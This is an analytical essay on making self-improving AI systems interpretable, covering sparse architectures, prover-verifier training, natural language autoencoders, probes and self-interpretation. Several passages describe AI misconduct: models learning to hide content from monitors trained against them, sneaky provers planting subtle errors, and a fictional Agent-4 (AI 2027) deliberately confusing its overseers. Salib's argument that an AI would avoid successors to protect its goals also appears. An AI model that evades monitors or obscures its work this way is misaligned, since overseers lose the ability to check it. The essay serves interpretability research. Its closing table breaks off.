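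Mixture-of-experts models provide wide layers with little activity using less computation, and Herbst and colleagues found that their neurons are cleaner even when nobody designs them for readability. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) aims to improve on this with MoE-X, whose router estimates which experts would activate the fewest neurons and sends each token to those. The researchers trained models on written records of chess games, where the positions of the pieces give a known set of concepts to look for. They scored each model by how well its best single neuron detected each property of the board. Sparser activity usually helped, but the sparsest models weren't always the most readable.

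*Concept bottleneck models* first compute a list of scores $\hat c = g(x)$ for named concepts, then make a prediction $\hat y = f(\hat c)$ from those scores alone. For example, a bird classifier might score wing colour and beak shape before naming a species. People can change a score and see how the answer changes. But if two species differ only in leg length, and nobody included that concept, the model can't tell them apart. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy for this reason. Some designs add a second path for information the concepts miss, and train it not to carry information that belongs in the concepts.

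*From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that developers should build concepts into language models rather than look for them after training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a language model with over 100,000 concepts, many more than earlier models of this kind. Its developers want to reach millions. A longer list of concepts should leave out less, but people would have many more names to check.

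| Design | Trained on | Measure of readability | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Python code | Size of the circuit for a task | 100 to 1,000 times the computing at equal ability |
| Brain-inspired modular training | Formulas, arithmetic, handwritten digits | Drawings of the wiring | Digit accuracy fell from 98.5 to 98.0 percent, and the error on one formula rose about tenfold |
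| Sparse Transformer | Children's stories | Predicting when a neuron fires | Neuron layers 8 times as wide at equal loss |
| MoE-X | Chess games and ordinary text | Match between neurons and the board | Reported as comparable to dense models, and better than GPT-2 at predicting text |
| Concept bottleneck | Mostly classification | Named concepts, by design | Often some accuracy |

These tradeoffs aren't directly comparable. A half-point drop in accuracy on handwritten digits means a third more errors, and nobody knows what the same wiring penalty would do to a large language model. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so matching it is a low bar.

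Ordinary models may also be more readable than these comparisons suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of standard language models described a computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders did. If better tools can find compact circuits in ordinary models, developers have less reason to accept the drawbacks of an architecture designed to be readable.

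### Pope's suggestion about sparsity

Pope's simple changes to training were adding L1 regularization and removing dropout. L1 regularization adds the sum of the absolute values of the weights or activations to the loss. Later experiments suggest that it isn't enough. When Liu and colleagues left connection length out of their wiring cost, it became ordinary L1 regularization and produced a network that was fairly sparse but not modular. Yang and colleagues tried L1 on activations and found that it was hard to tune and didn't reduce the number of active neurons.

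A network can lower an L1 penalty on its activations without switching any neurons off. If two neurons each have an activation of 2, the penalty is 4. If training shrinks both activations to 0.2 and makes the next layer's weights ten times larger, the penalty drops to 0.4, but the output is the same and both neurons are still active. The more successful designs set the number of nonzero weights or active neurons directly. That is also a simple change to training, so Pope was right that simple changes can make networks sparser, but L1 doesn't seem to be the best such change.

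Dropout switches off random neurons during training, which encourages a network to store the same information in several places. Training without it might therefore make representations tidier, but none of these experiments tested that separately.

### Building on the wrong concepts

John Wentworth objects to training for interpretability because designers may not know which concepts are needed to describe the world. If they choose the wrong ones, the network's representation will look like a mess. A medical model that had to express every diagnosis as a balance of four bodily humours would either diagnose badly or encode information about infections in its score for blood, making its readable labels misleading.

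Another participant in the same online discussion described the resulting dilemma. Ordinary deep learning can produce any concepts that work, including ones people may not recognise. Pushing the network towards sparsity leaves it nearly as messy as before if the push is weak, and severely impairs its performance if the push is strong. But if designers discovered some of the task's real structure, building it in would make the system both more capable and more readable. Convolutional image networks might be a modest example, since their design reflects the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture.

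A researcher who worked on the weight-sparse transformers replied that the estimate of 100 to 1,000 times was pessimistic, because the team had made little effort to be efficient. He doubted that the method would ever match frontier training, but he thought a model 100 times behind, or about one generation of GPT, would still be very valuable. He argued that a readable GPT-3 could teach us a great deal about how intelligence works, even if we didn't know how to build another. This is a good answer for scientists, who can learn from a weaker model, but it doesn't help a company decide whether its strongest system is safe unless the two systems work in similar ways.

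He also doubted that fully understanding a model would make it much cheaper to train, and expected ordinary research on performance to achieve more for the same effort. If he was right, a self-optimizing system would gain little from understanding its own workings, and would have little reason to stay readable.

### Whether the constraint would survive

A system that judged its redesigns only by performance would probably remove a constraint that reduced it. In a weight-sparse transformer, the constraint is a few lines of training code and a number, the share of weights kept nonzero. At a fixed model size, raising that number improves prediction. The system could also loosen the constraint gradually. If each redesign kept 10 percent more weights than the last, a model that started with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 would have more than 1 in 9 after 50 redesigns.

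Systems that write code have a similar problem. In *Position Paper*, Juliano (2019) proposed machine learning that produces source code instead of a table of weights. The finished program could include the learner and so keep updating itself. He warned that the score guiding the search for a program needn't reflect how legible the program is, and that code nobody can understand is just another opaque model. He therefore wanted legibility to come before efficiency.

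People could put the constraint where the system can't edit it, as Zhang and colleagues did with the procedure for choosing parents in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Weight sparsity is well suited to this, because a short program can count the zero weights in each new version and reject any version with too few. Checking that a concept score measures the concept it is named for is much harder.

A fixed rule can still leave loopholes. A limit of one nonzero weight in 1,000 allows a billion nonzero weights in a model with a trillion weights, far more than the tens of millions at which Gao and colleagues ran into trouble. They also exempted one dense table, which predicts the next token from the current one. This is harmless because everyone knows what its entries mean, but a system that could add exempt parts could move most of its computation into them. In a concept model, it could do the same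 with the second path. The check would have to cover the whole system, including any other models it calls.

The rule also lasts only as long as people want to keep it. A company that pays 100 times as much for computing as its competitors might remove it. But a system that can't remove the rule can still gain by reducing the extra computing that readability requires. Gao and colleagues list several inefficiencies it could work on, including neurons that never activate and slow routines for finding the largest weights. AlphaEvolve has already sped up other calculations used in training. If readable models needed only twice as much computing, rather than 100 times as much, many more developers might accept them.

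Making readability part of the objective is more flexible. The system would then give up readability only when the gain in performance outweighed the loss, according to weights people had set. Pope's worry that a system could satisfy the measure without becoming more readable would still apply.

If the readable structure matched the task well enough to improve performance, nobody would need to enforce it, because the system would benefit from keeping it. This is the most favourable case for Pope, but the designs tested so far have mostly had some drawback, and a structure that helps today could hinder the system once it finds a better one.

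Juliano suggested keeping two versions of a program. People would read and approve a slow, clear version, and the system would translate it into a fast one and produce a proof that the translation is correct, which a simple checker could verify. The system would have to make every change in the clear version first. This could work for ordinary code, but there is no comparable proof for a network that has only learned to imitate another one.

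Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate its activity into that of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change for the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and people would have to retrain the bridges after a redesign.

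Letting a system optimize itself freely and deleting most of its weights afterwards may not produce the same benefit, though it would be easier. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights from trained image classifiers and retrained what was left. The wiring became more modular, but the circuits for recognising particular classes contained slightly more nodes than before. These were image models, and far less sparse than OpenAI's, so the result might not hold for language models. If it does, people would have to apply the constraint while the system learns, and accept its drawbacks again each time the system retrains.

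## Training a system to make itself readable

A cap on nonzero weights enforces one kind of readability that people chose in advance. A self-optimizing system whose training objective included Pope's interpretability signal could find readable designs nobody had thought of, provided the signal actually measured interpretability.

### Pope's measure

In *The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, Pope starts from an experiment called *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, which linked facts such as the capital of France to particular neurons in a language model. A researcher asks for the capital and notes the probability $p$ that the model gives to "Paris". Gradients show which neurons that probability depends on most. The researcher suppresses those neurons and notes the new probability, $p'$. The score is the relative fall, averaged over many facts:

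$$\text{score} = \text{average of } \frac{p - p'}{p}.$$

If suppression lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.8 to 0.2, a drop of 75 percent, the tool has evidently found where the model stores the fact. If the probability falls only to 0.72, a drop of 10 percent, most of what produces the answer is somewhere else.

Pope would first retrain a model with different architectures and settings and compare the scores. He suspected that one setting, dropout, makes networks harder to interpret. If dropout switches off 10 percent of the neurons at random, a concept stored in one neuron disappears for one input in ten. The network needs three copies to keep the concept available 99.9 percent of the time ($1 - 0.1^3$), and a tool that finds and alters only one copy will barely change the answer. Pope cited work that reproduces dropout's benefits by other means, so he expected developers to lose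 little by removing it.

The score can also be part of the training objective, because each step in calculating it is differentiable. This requires *meta-gradients*, which are gradients of a quantity that depends on other gradients. They show how a small change to each weight would alter the list of important neurons and the effect of suppressing them. Training can then adjust the weights to increase that effect. Pope hoped this would concentrate each fact in the neurons the tool identifies.

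### How a model could satisfy the measure

Pope described his score as a measure of how well current techniques work on a model, and he worried that it could rise without the model becoming more readable. Suppose a model routes every fact through one neuron that works as a switch. Suppressing that neuron would take "Paris" from 0.8 to almost nothing, but it would do the same to "Rome" and everything else. The score would be nearly perfect even though the neuron has no particular connection with France. A better score would also require that suppressing the neuron leave unrelated facts intact, but somebody has to think of that condition before training starts.

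He also suggested penalising correlations between neurons, so that each one would be related to only a few others and the model would form small, separate circuits. He recognised that the neurons might instead develop more complex relationships that the penalty misses. For example, if one neuron's activity $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance and another's is $y = x^2$, their correlation is zero even though $x$ determines $y$.

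| $x$ | $y = x^2$ | $xy$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| average: 0 | average: 2/3 | average: 0 |

The covariance, on which the correlation depends, is the average of $xy$ minus the product of the other two averages:

$$0 - 0 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.$$

The correlation is therefore zero, even though $x$ determines $y$. (Adding 1 to every $x$, so that no activity is negative, doesn't change this.) A penalty on correlations would treat the two neurons as unconnected.

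A more general measure of dependence between pairs would catch this case but miss others. Suppose signals $a$ and $b$ are each set to 1 or −1 by separate fair coin tosses, and a third signal is $c = ab$. Knowing one signal doesn't help predict either of the others, but any two determine the third. A penalty would have to examine groups of three to detect this, and a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 167 billion such groups, compared with 50 million pairs.

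### Lessons for a student network

Pope's other proposal is to train a large model to teach smaller ones well. It depends on whether what the smaller models learn easily is also easy for people to understand. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) tested this on a small scale. A teacher network that knew a concept chose examples of it, and a student network had to guess the concept from those examples.

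When the two networks trained together, the student learned well, but the teacher's examples made no sense to people. The two networks could settle on any code that worked, such as using a picture of a giraffe to mean "dog". Milli and colleagues then trained the networks in two stages. The student first learned from random examples of each concept, and then the researchers froze it and trained the teacher to choose examples for it.

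The two-stage teacher used examples that a person might choose. To convey a rectangle with two points, it picked points near opposite corners. To convey "red", it showed a large red square without a border and then a small red circle with one, so that they shared only their colour. For concepts of this kind, 87 percent of its pairs shared only the required properties, compared with 36 percent of random pairs and none of the jointly trained teacher's pairs. To teach a group of animals, it always picked two whose closest common category was that group. The jointly trained teacher did so at most 20 percent of the time.

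People learned a little more from the two-stage lessons than from random examples. They classified new shapes correctly 76 percent of the time instead of 71. In a harder task, where they had to work out which two lengths of line were typical of a concept, they got 18 percent of the concepts right instead of 8. Many seem to have assumed there was only one typical length. Milli and colleagues didn't test people on the jointly trained lessons, so the results don't measure how much less people would have learned from those.

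Pope's student models would learn from the large model while it adapted to them, which is closer to joint training. Using several students might not prevent a private code, since all of them could learn the same one. Milli and colleagues' results suggest training the students on ordinary data first and then freezing them. The freezing seems to matter, because starting joint training with a student that had already learned from ordinary examples didn't help. A self-optimizing system would probably outgrow its frozen students, and people would then have to train new ones that had never learned from it. These experiments also concern only the examples that a teacher shows, whereas Pope hoped to make the large model's internal representations readable.

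### Solutions that a weaker model can check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests a related idea on written solutions to school mathematics problems. A large language model, the prover, wrote the solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether they were correct. The paper defines solutions as checkable if the verifier accepts the correct ones and no similar prover can make it accept an incorrect one.

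In each round of training, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trained in two roles, both of which rewarded it for solutions that the verifier rated highly. The solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The next verifier trained on the sneaky solutions, so the same trick stopped working.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and a father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution multiplied 9 by 5 and got 36. A later one contained a misreading of the problem. It multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, then did the remaining arithmetic correctly and got 75. The second error is easier to miss because every calculation is right.

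In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues gave human checkers 45 seconds per solution. Training the prover only to get correct answers made its solutions longer and eventually almost unintelligible. The checkers made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimized ones. After training with the prover-verifier game, the prover's solutions ended up as easy to check as they had been at the start, and the prover was considerably more accurate.

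The prover trained to write readable solutions gained only about half as much accuracy as the prover trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final figures as 60 percent correct for the first and 80 percent for the second. That is a lot of accuracy to lose for readable solutions to easy problems.

The human result is encouraging for Pope, because training that involved only machines produced text that people could check better. The result also depended on the verifier's size. The game worked well when the verifier had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. A verifier ten times smaller than that range produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover produced strong provers, but their solutions were also hard to read. Kirchner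 and colleagues thought there were real reasons for this pattern, though they couldn't rule out that badly chosen settings had caused it.

Choosing how capable the verifier should be would get harder as a self-optimizing system improved. A verifier with a thousandth of the system's compute might eventually be more capable than a person, and the solutions it could check might be far too difficult for people to check. A much weaker verifier might be unable to check the system's solutions at all.

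A checkable solution also needn't describe how the prover found its answer. Kim and Lee separated the two tasks by training one model to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a checkable form while keeping the answer. The solver got 57.0 percent of test problems right and the translator 56.9 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for a prover trained in a version of the ordinary game. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and they thought the ordinary prover might have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. Translation loses almost no accuracy, but it preserves only the final answer, so the translator can write a sound argument unrelated to the solver's.

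### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can learn things from text that a person wouldn't see in it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and repeat it with variations. A teacher model receives an instruction to love cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers keep only the outputs made up entirely of numbers and separators, and train a student on them without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat".

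Nief and colleagues found the effect in more cases than the original study had, but they also found it fragile. They trained students mostly with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. In one set of tests, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. At the best size of add-on, this rose to 50.4 percent when the instructions that introduced the model were the same in training and testing, but only to 12.9 percent when the test left them out. The effect faded when the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

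Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an artifact of the training method, and their evidence is strong for the open models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues also found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which Nief and colleagues couldn't examine because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. A system that trains a successor on its own output might therefore pass on a trait under some conditions and not others, and someone who read the training data couldn't tell which.

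The experiments with mathematics and with numbers support different conclusions because the students had different tasks. Kirchner's verifier had to judge an argument, much as human checkers did with the same text. The student in the wolf experiment only had to imitate the teacher's numbers, and it could exploit regularities that mean nothing to a person. If a student learns easily from a model, the information is in a form that this student can use. That is weak evidence that people could use it too, unless the student formed its habits independently of the teacher, has limits somewhat like ours, and does the task that we would have to do.

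Pope's request for students with different architectures would help with one of these problems, since a quirk that one network can exploit may be useless to another. But it wouldn't make the students' shared abilities resemble human ones, so the proposal would still need tests with people. Kirchner's result is a reason to think those tests would be worth running.

### Models trained to describe activations

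A more direct approach is to train a model to describe internal activity in words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about activations, the lists of numbers inside a network as it works. The trained model, called an oracle, is a copy of the model under study with a small trained add-on, and researchers insert the activations into its input alongside a question in plain English (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026). Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles worked on kinds of input they weren't trained on and matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests.

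An oracle's training uses questions with known answers. The harder case is an activation for which nobody knows what the right description would be. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dealt with this by training two models together. A *verbalizer* turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and a *reconstructor* has to recover the activation from the text alone:

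$$h \;\longrightarrow\; z \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{h}.$$

The verbalizer's reward increases as the reconstructed activation $\hat{h}$ gets closer to the original $h$. A description good enough to rebuild the activation presumably contains much of its information. A sparse autoencoder works in a similar way, but its middle stage is a list of features that people have to label afterwards, while the verbalizer's description is already in English.

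The verbalizer begins with ordinary supervised training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a penalty that then discourages it from moving far from its original writing style. Without such a penalty, the verbalizer could earn a higher reward by replacing its English with a code. The penalty protects the style of the text but doesn't prevent well-written false statements.

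### Checking the descriptions

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that reconstructions improved and the text explanations became more informative during training. But according to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the explanations contained verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate of these claims didn't fall with training. Both findings can be true if the explanations become more informative while the share of invented detail stays the same.

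A good reconstruction shows that the description distinguishes one activation from others. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but simple classifiers that read the activations directly were better at categorizing them. An explanation may therefore identify an activation reliably, as a shelf mark identifies a library book, without describing what it contains.

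Tests with known answers are more informative. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by people with nine different native languages. A writer's first language may help a model predict the next word, but the model's training as an assistant probably didn't teach it to mention that language, so researchers can check whether the explanation mentions it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. They described how each model's activations differed from the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models. Their autoencoders still worked after light retraining of the model under study, although the quality fell noticeably for the largest model.

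*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims in explanations by changing them and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. For instance, if an explanation mentions a debt of 40 pounds, the test changes 40 to 400. If the reconstruction doesn't get worse, the high score was no evidence for the number. Of 1,517 specific claims from a publicly released autoencoder, the reconstruction depended on only about 2 percent. The test misses some claims that matter, so this is a lower bound. Still, the explanations seem to have captured the general subject of a text and filled in details that were mostly absent from the activation.

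Dingeto then used artificial stories in which the content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A second reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer relied much less on the false wording but still relied on the true claims. Milli and colleagues saw the same failure when a teacher and student trained together. Dingeto's work is a preprint by one researcher at a company, and its setting was very simple, so the codes may be less common in larger systems.

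An oracle can fail to name a concept that is present in an activation, so a concept's absence from its answer is weak evidence that the activation lacks it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) finds that the confidence that oracles state in words is usually too high. It also describes a method that reduces false answers by asking for several and keeping only those that mostly agree, though this can't correct an error that the oracle makes every time.

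### Training the model that people want to read

All these methods train a separate system to interpret the model under study, without changing the model. Pope proposes changing the model itself, and Dingeto tested three similar approaches.

The most obvious method was to train the model so that its activations moved closer to their own reconstructions. The reconstructions became more accurate because this training removed information they had missed. Content that a classifier could previously find in the activations disappeared, though the model predicted text as well as before. A self-optimizing system trained to be easy to explain could improve its score in the same way, by keeping less information in the parts that people examine.

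Another approach was to keep a fixed *probe*, a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations, while training continued. The probe's accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 training steps. The activations still contained the information, but in a different arrangement, and comparing activations from before and after restored the probe without new labels. Redesigning the architecture could change the activations much more, and even their number of entries might differ.

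The method that worked gave the model an extra task during training. Small classifiers had to predict chosen facts from its activations, and their errors counted towards its loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{text prediction loss} + w \times \text{classifier loss}.$$

The right answers came from outside the model, so it couldn't do well by simplifying its activations. In the artificial stories, new probes could then read the chosen content perfectly, and new verbalizers stated it correctly almost every time.

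Dingeto repeated this with Pythia-160M, a small language model, and tested whether new probes could detect words from a chosen list. With a list of 64 words, the probes detected them much better than in an unmodified model. Prediction loss rose by 0.010 nats, which is too small to distinguish from zero and would lower the typical probability of the right next token by about 1 percent. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which would lower that probability by 13 to 18 percent. Predictions may therefore worsen quickly as people try to keep more content readable. They also have to choose that content beforehand, as with concept bottleneck models. Verbalizers gained less than probes, since they stated the chosen content correctly less than half the time.

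One version with 512 words failed in the way Pope had warned about. Each word was absent from most texts, so the classifiers got a low loss by always predicting "absent". The training measure looked excellent, but nothing had become readable. Dingeto could see this only by testing the result with new probes that had not been used in training. The failure did not require a deceptive model, and giving present and absent words equal weight fixed it.

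### Internal readings as a reward

Probes can also supply rewards for behaviour. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes training a language model to correct or withdraw claims it has made up. Checking every claim against outside sources would be slow and expensive, so the researchers had a stronger model label examples, trained probes to predict those labels from internal features, and used the probes' output as the reward. They trained separate probes for corrections and withdrawals because the two are judged by different standards.

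The argument for training a system to be readable is that its activations may contain useful information that its answers leave out. If a model represents some of its claims as doubtful, training can use that representation even for questions without an answer key. Probes also use little enough compute to score every answer. A reward for readability would favor redesigns that keep a self-optimizing system readable.

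The main argument against training a system to make itself readable is that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide what the monitor is meant to detect. People would then have a worse model and would also lose a source of evidence about it. Suppose a probe for deception reports fewer cases after training. If the probe wasn't used in training, this is some evidence that the model deceives people less. If the model was rewarded for low readings, the same fall could mean the probe has stopped working.

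The two arguments apply to different uses. Dingeto's extra task rewards a model for keeping a known fact readable, whatever the fact is, and anyone can compare the reading with the right answer. Rewarding a low reading for deception is much riskier, because people usually don't know the right answer and rely on the probe for it. Training on made-up claims falls between the two, because people can check a sample of the claims but the model is still rewarded for a particular reading. Training on readings seems reasonable where independent answers exist, but a poor idea for the few signals that people would rely on to catch a system misleading them.

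### Measures kept out of training

Pope's safeguard was to compare against independent measures of interpretability. Dingeto's probes and second reconstructor are examples, and they work because the model could not adapt to them. *Features as Rewards* likewise separates the probes used for monitoring from those used for rewards. It also trains the reward probes on the original model's features, so the readings can come from a copy of the model that training doesn't alter.

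Kirchner and colleagues suggest leaving a model's chain of thought alone and training a second model to write the readable version, as Kim and Lee later did. This avoids putting training pressure on the text the model reasons in. People would still need a way to compare the two texts, because matching final answers are only weak evidence that the steps match.

A measure can also enter training by accident. Suppose a self-optimizing system produces 100 equally readable versions, and people score each one on a measure hidden from the system. If random error typically moves a score by 5 points, the highest-scoring version will score about 12 points too high. If people keep that version and repeat the process, they are optimizing the hidden measure themselves, though more slowly than the system would. They could avoid this by using some measures to choose between versions and others only to judge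 the chosen version. The second group would have to include tests in which people predict what the system will do, since a system can pass every automatic test and still be unreadable to people.

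## AI systems that interpret themselves and one another

People may not have enough time to interpret every new version of a self-optimizing system, so AI systems might have to do most of the interpreting. A system might even interpret itself to improve its own design. An engineer who understands a machine can usually improve it faster than one who changes parts at random, so a system that understood its own network might redesign it better than one that didn't. It might also replace tangled circuits with simpler ones, which people could perhaps understand too.

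### Rewriting a network as code

*AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story, describes how an AI system could learn to interpret itself. A fictional company, OpenBrain, runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher named Agent-4, which has no built-in knowledge of how its own network works. The copies first study tiny networks and rewrite them as efficient algorithms. They then find out which methods still work on larger networks, and finally apply those methods to Agent-4. The result is Agent-5, a mixture of neural network and ordinary program, with many of its weights rewritten as code that is readable but "very long and arcane".

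In the scenario, this would make the system more capable for two reasons. First, gradient descent works in small steps, so it can get stuck at a design that only a large change would improve. A system that understood the design could make that change directly. Second, networks tend to learn narrow rules of thumb even where a general method exists. Language models, for example, are much worse at arithmetic than a calculator, and using one as a tool takes extra time. A designer who understood the network could build an exact calculator into it.

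Researchers have already found a circuit in a small network that code could replace. For *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. The network had learned to turn each number into an angle and combine the angles with a rule from trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

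It did this for several values of $w$ and chose the answer $c$ that made $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ largest overall. On a 12-hour clock, with $w$ equal to 30 degrees, 9 and 5 become 270 and 150 degrees, which add up to 420 degrees. That is the same angle as 60 degrees, which stands for 2. A programmer would just add the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 12.

The 2023 forum post *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* predicts that an AI will make this kind of replacement throughout its own network, and describes this as extremely dangerous. Once its thinking was in code, the AI could improve the code by reasoning about it instead of through an expensive training run, so a shortage of computing power or data for training would no longer slow it down. The writer expects the AI's abilities to grow faster than whatever safe behaviour its developers had trained into it. The post recommends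 that no laboratory let an AI examine its own weights, but accepts narrow tools that help people with interpretability.

The post's shakiest assumption, by its own account, is that the extracted algorithms would run efficiently on available hardware. Graphics processors are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is also why weight-sparse transformers are so inefficient. Even if a system understood its network perfectly, the original network might still run faster than the code extracted from it.

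### How much would compress

A commenter who had worked with neural networks for a couple of decades agreed that some abilities would become much more efficient as code, but thought most would not. Arithmetic is unusually well suited to code because people know exactly how it works and there is nothing more to learn about it. When someone plans a journey, the search through possible routes may follow a short algorithm, but most of the skill is in judging which routes are worth considering, which depends on many associations that a network stores well. The commenter also pointed out that a network can keep learning, while code that replaces it may not.

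The original poster replied that only part of the network would need to become code, and that learning favours designs it can reach by small steps. Evolution never produced steel bones, although they would be stronger, because no series of small improvements leads to them. Similarly, there might be algorithms much better than anything gradient descent can find.

Their disagreement is largely about how much of a system's computation could become code. If a fraction $f$ of it became code that took almost no time to run, and the rest stayed the same, the system would run faster by a factor of

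$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

Replacing a tenth of the computation would make the system only 11 percent faster, while replacing nine tenths would make it ten times as fast. This formula leaves out any accuracy that better algorithms could add.

Experiments so far have converted only small networks into code. *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), by Eric Michaud, Isaac Liao and colleagues, describes a program that turns a trained recurrent network into Python code. It translates the network's internal states into whole numbers or bits, then searches for formulas that give the next state and the output. It succeeded on 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 for which GPT-4 could not write a working program.

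People chose those tasks because short programs for them exist, so the results are weak evidence of how much of a language model would compress. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites work that found language models placing numbers along helices and adding them by rotation, much like the small network with its clock. But this is also arithmetic, and most of what a language model knows is more like Byrnes's example of the colour of tires, which can't be worked out from a formula. Short rules for single weights also failed for almost all the weights in ordinary dense models. This evidence supports the commenter's view, although an AI might find structure that human researchers have missed.

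### What models can report about themselves

If a system could report what was happening inside it, interpreting it could take much less work. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can do this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produced in a model, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. When the pattern came from text in capital letters, for example, the model reported something about loudness or shouting. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best settings. It never claimed to notice an injected thought in control trials, where nothing had been injected, so its correct reports were unlikely to be guesses.

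Newer models may do better, since the most capable models in the experiment did best. But naming one strong concept is much easier than describing an algorithm. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, as schools teach. It had apparently learned to explain addition from human texts, separately from learning to do it.

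A system redesigning itself could not rely on such reports. It would have to study its weights and activity with the tools an outside researcher would use, which agrees with *AI 2027*. A system therefore has no great advantage over an equally capable AI in interpreting its own network, and developers could give the work to a separate system. A commenter on the forum post similarly noted that researchers who discuss automated interpretability usually mean outside tools, not a system studying itself.

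### Readable to the system, unreadable to people

Agent-5's code would be easier to study than a table of weights. People could search it, run parts of it separately and check it with other programs. But they might still not understand it. In the scenario, Agent-4 discovers algorithms that no human knows, so the code would lack the familiar patterns that helped Chen and colleagues simplify Lion.

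The code might not have small, separate parts either. Thompson's evolutionary search ignored the boundaries that human engineers rely on, and a system that could keep track of 10,000 variables at once would have little need for them.

A system could also make its work hard to understand on purpose. In the story, Agent-4 chooses interpretability research partly because people will struggle to follow it. When its human overseers ask for explanations, it says the work is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing answers. The story isn't evidence that this is likely, but it identifies a weakness in the hopeful version of the argument. Even if a system understands itself well enough to explain its work clearly, someone still has to get it to do so.

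### Why a system might not build a successor

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that a system able to improve itself would usually do so. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens people. He notes that words such as "fear" and "want" can be metaphors here, because his argument only requires that the system act as if it had reasons.

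Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal into paper clip shapes. It then trains a stronger successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster than bending them and learns to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the developers' measure, but it will use up metal that the first AI would have bent.

The first AI can easily copy the reward function, which is ordinary code, but it would have to interpret its own learned goals before copying them, because they are spread across billions of weights. Salib concludes that aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.

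Whether an AI improves itself then depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself and aligning the result. Salib thinks they will most likely arrive in that order, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off around human ability until someone learns how to align a successor, at least if the AIs get to decide.

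Other forum users objected that a system could improve with little risk to its goals, for example by running on faster processors, using a calculator or a search engine, or making copies that it deletes after each task. Salib agreed that some changes are less risky but thought they were less likely to produce a very large gain. He also warned that copies could compete with one another and that even a large increase in speed might change a system's priorities. Another suggestion was that a system could make small changes and undo any that went wrong, but Salib replied that the changed system might not want to go back.

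If both sides are right, a cautious system would make some changes much sooner than others.

| Change | Risk to the system's present goals | What happens to people's explanations of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Faster hardware | Low, unless the change in speed is very large | They still hold |
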